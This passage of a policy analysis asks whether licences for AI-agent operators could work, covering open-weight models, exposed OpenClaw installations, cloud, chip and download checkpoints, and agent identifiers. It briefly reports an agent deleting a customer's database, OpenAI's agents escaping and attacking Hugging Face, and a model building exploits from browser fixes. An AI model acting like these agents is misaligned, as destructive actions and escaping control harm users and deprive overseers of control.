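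Government testers have found longer gaps. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models of mid-2026 had the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In April, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

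Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

Those months matter to a criminal who wants the newest hacking skills, but hardly matter for accidents, because an older model can also merge the wrong customer records. The free models of December 2026 are much more capable than whatever model was behind the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database in July 2025.

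### What runs at home

The largest open models won't run on an ordinary computer. Pinggy, a company that makes networking tools, found that the only consumer machine that could hold GLM-5.3 was Apple's Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory.

Smaller models need much less hardware. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, "purpose-built for autonomous agentic tasks on consumer hardware". Pinggy says the model is about 17 GB, which fits on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

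People who run models at home give up some quality and a lot of speed. On one index in September 2026, the best model that fitted on a single graphics card scored 23 points below the overall leader, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The programming blog Pedal Assist Coding found that the small model Qwen 3.8 took 15 to 20 times as long as a hosted Claude model on some work. Ellis reports "real, caveated value" from local models in his small software business in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. Slowness matters less to a hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight than to someone waiting for an answer.

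### How fast OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is free software that turns a model into an agent on the user's own computer. The model can be a closed one that the user pays for or an open one that runs on the same machine. At the end of January 2026 its creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote that the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and had drawn two million visitors in a week. Users star projects to bookmark them, so stars measure interest more than use. Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw, because anyone can install it without registering.

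Security researchers can count only the installations that strangers can reach over the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 on 31 January, and Censys found 63,070 at the end of March (longform.social). SecurityScorecard, another security company, had found more than 40,000 by 9 February (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Three days later its latest count was more than 135,000 (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). The two companies use different methods and measure different things (longform.social).

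These figures leave out everyone who kept their agent off the public internet, so they are closer to a count of mistakes than a count of users. These mistakes had serious consequences. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) records that attackers took over systems and stole data in several countries.

It isn't clear how much the operators were to blame. According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the operators would have had to change a setting. But Techzine, citing SecurityScorecard, reports that the default opened the agent to the whole internet. If Techzine is right, a safer default could have prevented much of the exposure without requiring operators to take a course.

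Governments responded with warnings and workplace bans. Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned about flaws in OpenClaw. In March Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install it on office computers. Meanwhile a district of Shenzhen was offering subsidies to firms that built on it. A workplace ban is fairly easy to enforce because employers control their own computers, but it wouldn't cover most people who run an agent at home.

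### The company that runs the model

Both detailed proposals for a user licence assign the licence check to the company whose servers run the model. That company is probably best placed to do it, because it can already monitor an agent and cut it off. Checking a licence number would cost little once the company had confirmed who the customer was.

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce a licence requirement on people who run their own copies. AISI points out that once a developer releases the weights, it permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

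But many people who use open models pay a hosting company to run them, and that company could check for a licence too. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, had open weights. A government could require hosts in its own country to check licences, but it would have little power over hosts abroad.

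Mozilla's survey of software developers found that 21% used only closed models, 29% used only open ones and 50% used both. This suggests that if only closed-model companies checked licences, the checks would reach roughly 21% to 71% of developers, depending on which models those who used both chose for their riskiest agents. Ordinary firms probably depend more on closed models than developers do, because firms tend to buy finished products.

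Some firms might switch to open models hosted abroad to avoid the exam. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the leading open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Open models can also be much cheaper. On cybersecurity tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. A firm that moved to a foreign host could therefore avoid a £200 course and cut its bills.

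### Cloud companies and chips

People who download a model but have no suitable computer can rent one from a cloud company. The company knows who pays and how much computing they use, but it normally can't tell whether a rented machine is running an agent or a shop's website. Checking licences at the cloud company would burden every customer to find the few who run dangerous agents.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. These checks would help investigators trace some misuse, but they would not test anyone or cover American customers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest in the online publication AI Frontiers that agents should have to provide more than an identity before they can rent AI chips or open bank accounts.

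Cloud companies could probably prevent more accidents by looking for unsafe agents than by checking licences. SiliconANGLE reports that the exposed OpenClaw installations clustered at the major cloud and hosting providers. Those providers could scan their own networks and tell the owners which setting to change.

A government could also build the licence into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would work only while they held a valid digital licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and checks what goes in and out. The second processor could, for example, require an unexpired licence for any computation above a certain size, and block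 the chip if the owner failed to install an update every few months.

This would do little to control who runs agents. Both proposals cover the advanced chips that companies use to develop the most powerful models. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Gaming cards would be outside the scheme, and those people already own don't have the extra processor. Extending the scheme to every home computer would be expensive and intrusive. A limit on the size of a computation also wouldn't separate harmless from dangerous work, since paying a refund may take no more computing than writing a poem.

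### The site that hosts the software

Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could ask for a licence before letting anyone download agent software or a model. Hugging Face already lets developers require people to request access to a model. The site can record which account downloaded a file, but not what the person does with it afterwards.

The download is the weakest point at which to check for a licence, because one lawful download can supply everyone else. Meta, for example, released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to pass on copies. A check would also delay students and researchers who never intend to give an agent access to anything valuable.

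Hosts and developers could do more good through safer defaults and prompt updates. OpenClaw's developers fixed several serious flaws on 29 January, but Techzine reports that most of the exposed installations were still running older versions.

### Websites, banks and payment networks

An agent on a home computer usually has to contact another system before it can harm a stranger. A website or bank can therefore set conditions for an agent even if its model was free to download.

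Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, recommends that a service make three checks before it does anything important for an agent:

1. Who runs the agent? The service checks a digital signature and refuses the request if there isn't one.
2. What did the person allow? The permission must cover this exact action and must still be valid.
3. Is the request within the service's own limits? The service might cap spending, or ask the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

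If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt. The third check is especially valuable because it still works if an outsider has hijacked a properly registered agent.

It also works on agents that the service doesn't recognise. Loosemore warns that an agent using a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer, so a service can't rely on spotting it. A bank that caps payments to each new payee at £500 on the first day is protected whether a person or an agent makes the payment.

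### How an agent identifier would work

The first of Loosemore's checks needs a way to connect an agent to somebody responsible for it. Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme that does this without telling every website who that person is. If the ten-person firm used an agent to buy office supplies, it would work like this:

1. The firm registers the agent with an independent registry, which records the firm as the legal person responsible for it.
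2. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing sign-in systems, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier, so two websites can't work out that they have the same customer.
3. The firm adds a profile of the agent. It lists the model the agent uses, how the model did in tests, what the agent may do and who approved it.
4. The seller decides how much to check. It might ignore the identifier for a box of paper, confirm that it exists for a new printer, and ask for part of the profile before accepting a £20,000 order.
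5. If the agent causes harm, the seller can ask the registry to trace it. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a car's number plate, which means little to other drivers but lets the authorities find the owner. The registry would also have to track agents that people copy, split or merge. Some agents might exist for only 20 milliseconds.

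According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the link to a legal person matters because current technical standards can show that someone authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise it.

The scheme is registration, not licensing, because it doesn't test the operator. A licence would be easy to add, though, since the profile could show whether the operator held one and a bank could require a licence for payments above a certain size. Hadfield and colleagues think their scheme could start without a new law or government body, unlike the register in the AI AGENT Act. But most people with something to hide won't use a voluntary identifier until enough websites and banks refuse agents without one.

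Strict checks also have drawbacks. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people might have to keep proving they aren't agents, and that tight limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity check and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that AI companies train agents not to use cryptocurrencies without explicit human instruction. That could work for closed models, but people who download an open model can undo that training.

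### The firm and the hobbyist

Suppose the hobbyist from the discussion of liability lives abroad and runs a downloaded model on a gaming graphics card. The table compares him with the ten-person firm, whose agent runs on a closed model.

| Checkpoint | Ten-person firm | Anonymous hobbyist abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the model | Knows the company that packaged the agent, which knows the firm | None |
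| Cloud company | Knows the packaging company | None |
| Licensed chips | May cover the data centre, but not the firm | Don't include his gaming card |
| Software host | Has no contact with the firm | May know an account name |
| Websites | Can ask for an identifier | May see an ordinary visitor |
| Bank or payment network | Knows the firm and can cap its refunds | Can check him only if he uses one |

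None of these checkpoints would automatically cover the bookkeeper, because the AI developer sells to the packaging company, which sells to the firm. A licensing law would have to require the packaging company to ask each customer for a named licence holder, and require the firm to prevent everyone else from running the agent. That is feasible because the packaging company already has a contract with the firm and can suspend its account.

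The hobbyist could go a whole day without facing a check he couldn't ignore. The best way to protect other people from him is to limit what any stranger's account can do, which works without revealing who he is.

### Drones, car tax and unlicensed drivers

Other rules that apply to millions of people give some idea of how many would get a licence. The United States began requiring owners of small drones to register in December 2015, and nearly 300,000 did so in the first 30 days. Registration was quick and cost $5. The compliance rate is hard to calculate because one registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones and nobody knows how many people own one. A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year.

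Most drones must now broadcast an identifier while they fly. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that many police forces knew little about this system or how to use it. Agent identifiers could have a similar problem if websites received them but nobody followed up complaints.

Compliance can be very high when checks are automatic. British police and licensing officials use cameras that read number plates to find untaxed vehicles. Roadside surveys by the Department for Transport found that about 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed in 2023. An AI company could similarly check every request, but only from agents that use its servers.

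A licensing rule can miss much of the harm even when most people comply, because those who ignore it may cause more than their share. David DeYoung and colleagues (1997) estimated that unlicensed drivers in California were 4.9 times as likely to cause a fatal crash as drivers with a valid licence. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, found that 18% of fatal crashes in the United States from 2007 to 2009 involved a driver without a valid licence.

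Unlicensed drivers may be dangerous for reasons other than having missed a test. Some lost their licence for drunk driving, and others were reckless before they started driving.

### The case for open models

Defenders of open-source AI can argue that open models solve some of the problems a licence is meant to address. If the ten-person firm ran its agent on its own computer, its customers' details would never have to leave the building. The model would also stay the same until the firm chose to replace it, so the bookkeeper's 300 correct refunds would remain good evidence about the agent she was using.

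Open models also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on their phones. These people could adapt a model without asking a company for permission. Having to get a licence from a foreign company or government might stop them, even though their tools pose almost no danger.

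Security is the most contested part of the argument. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, saying that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

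Papadatos has the better argument about the most dangerous capabilities, because nobody can recall a model after its release. That is a reason for developers to test a model before they publish it, but it doesn't justify examining everyone who downloads it. A general ban also looks unlikely, since Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

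### How much of the harm would a licence reach?

Supporters of licensing can say that a partial check would still reach most businesses. Opponents can say that it would burden careful people and miss dangerous ones. The disagreement is partly about a number. If *s* is the share of operators who hold a licence, and an operator without one causes *r* times as much preventable harm on average, then:

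coverage = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

| Operators with a licence | Unlicensed operators cause half as much harm each | The same harm | Five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 64% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 17% |

Supporters' best argument is that *r* could be below 1 for accidents. Most people without a licence would probably be hobbyists, whose agents can mainly damage their own files, while firms hold customer records and large payment accounts. Firms are also easier to reach, because they have registered names, bank accounts and often insurers.

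The OpenClaw installations support the opponents' case. Thousands of people put agents on the open internet and then failed to install a security update, and people who ignore updates may well ignore a licence too. If those people behaved like unlicensed drivers, 70% compliance would give coverage of only about a third.

A coverage of 0.6 is still a reasonable guess for accidents, but anything from 0.3 to 0.8 is plausible. With the earlier guesses for the other two factors, a licence would reduce accidents by between 1.2% and 3.2%. A licence that applied only to agents with access to payment accounts would probably have coverage near the top of the range, because banks could help enforce it.

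A licence would cover a much smaller share of deliberate misuse. Criminals would have to pass a check only for tasks that a downloaded model can't do, just as people can avoid a gun permit by building a gun at home. A licence or a trusted access programme for the newest closed models would therefore mostly delay misuse. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare, and on current measurements it lasts three to ten months.

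Defenders need that time. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A licence couldn't stop someone from doing this with a downloaded copy of the model, but browser makers could deliver their fixes sooner.
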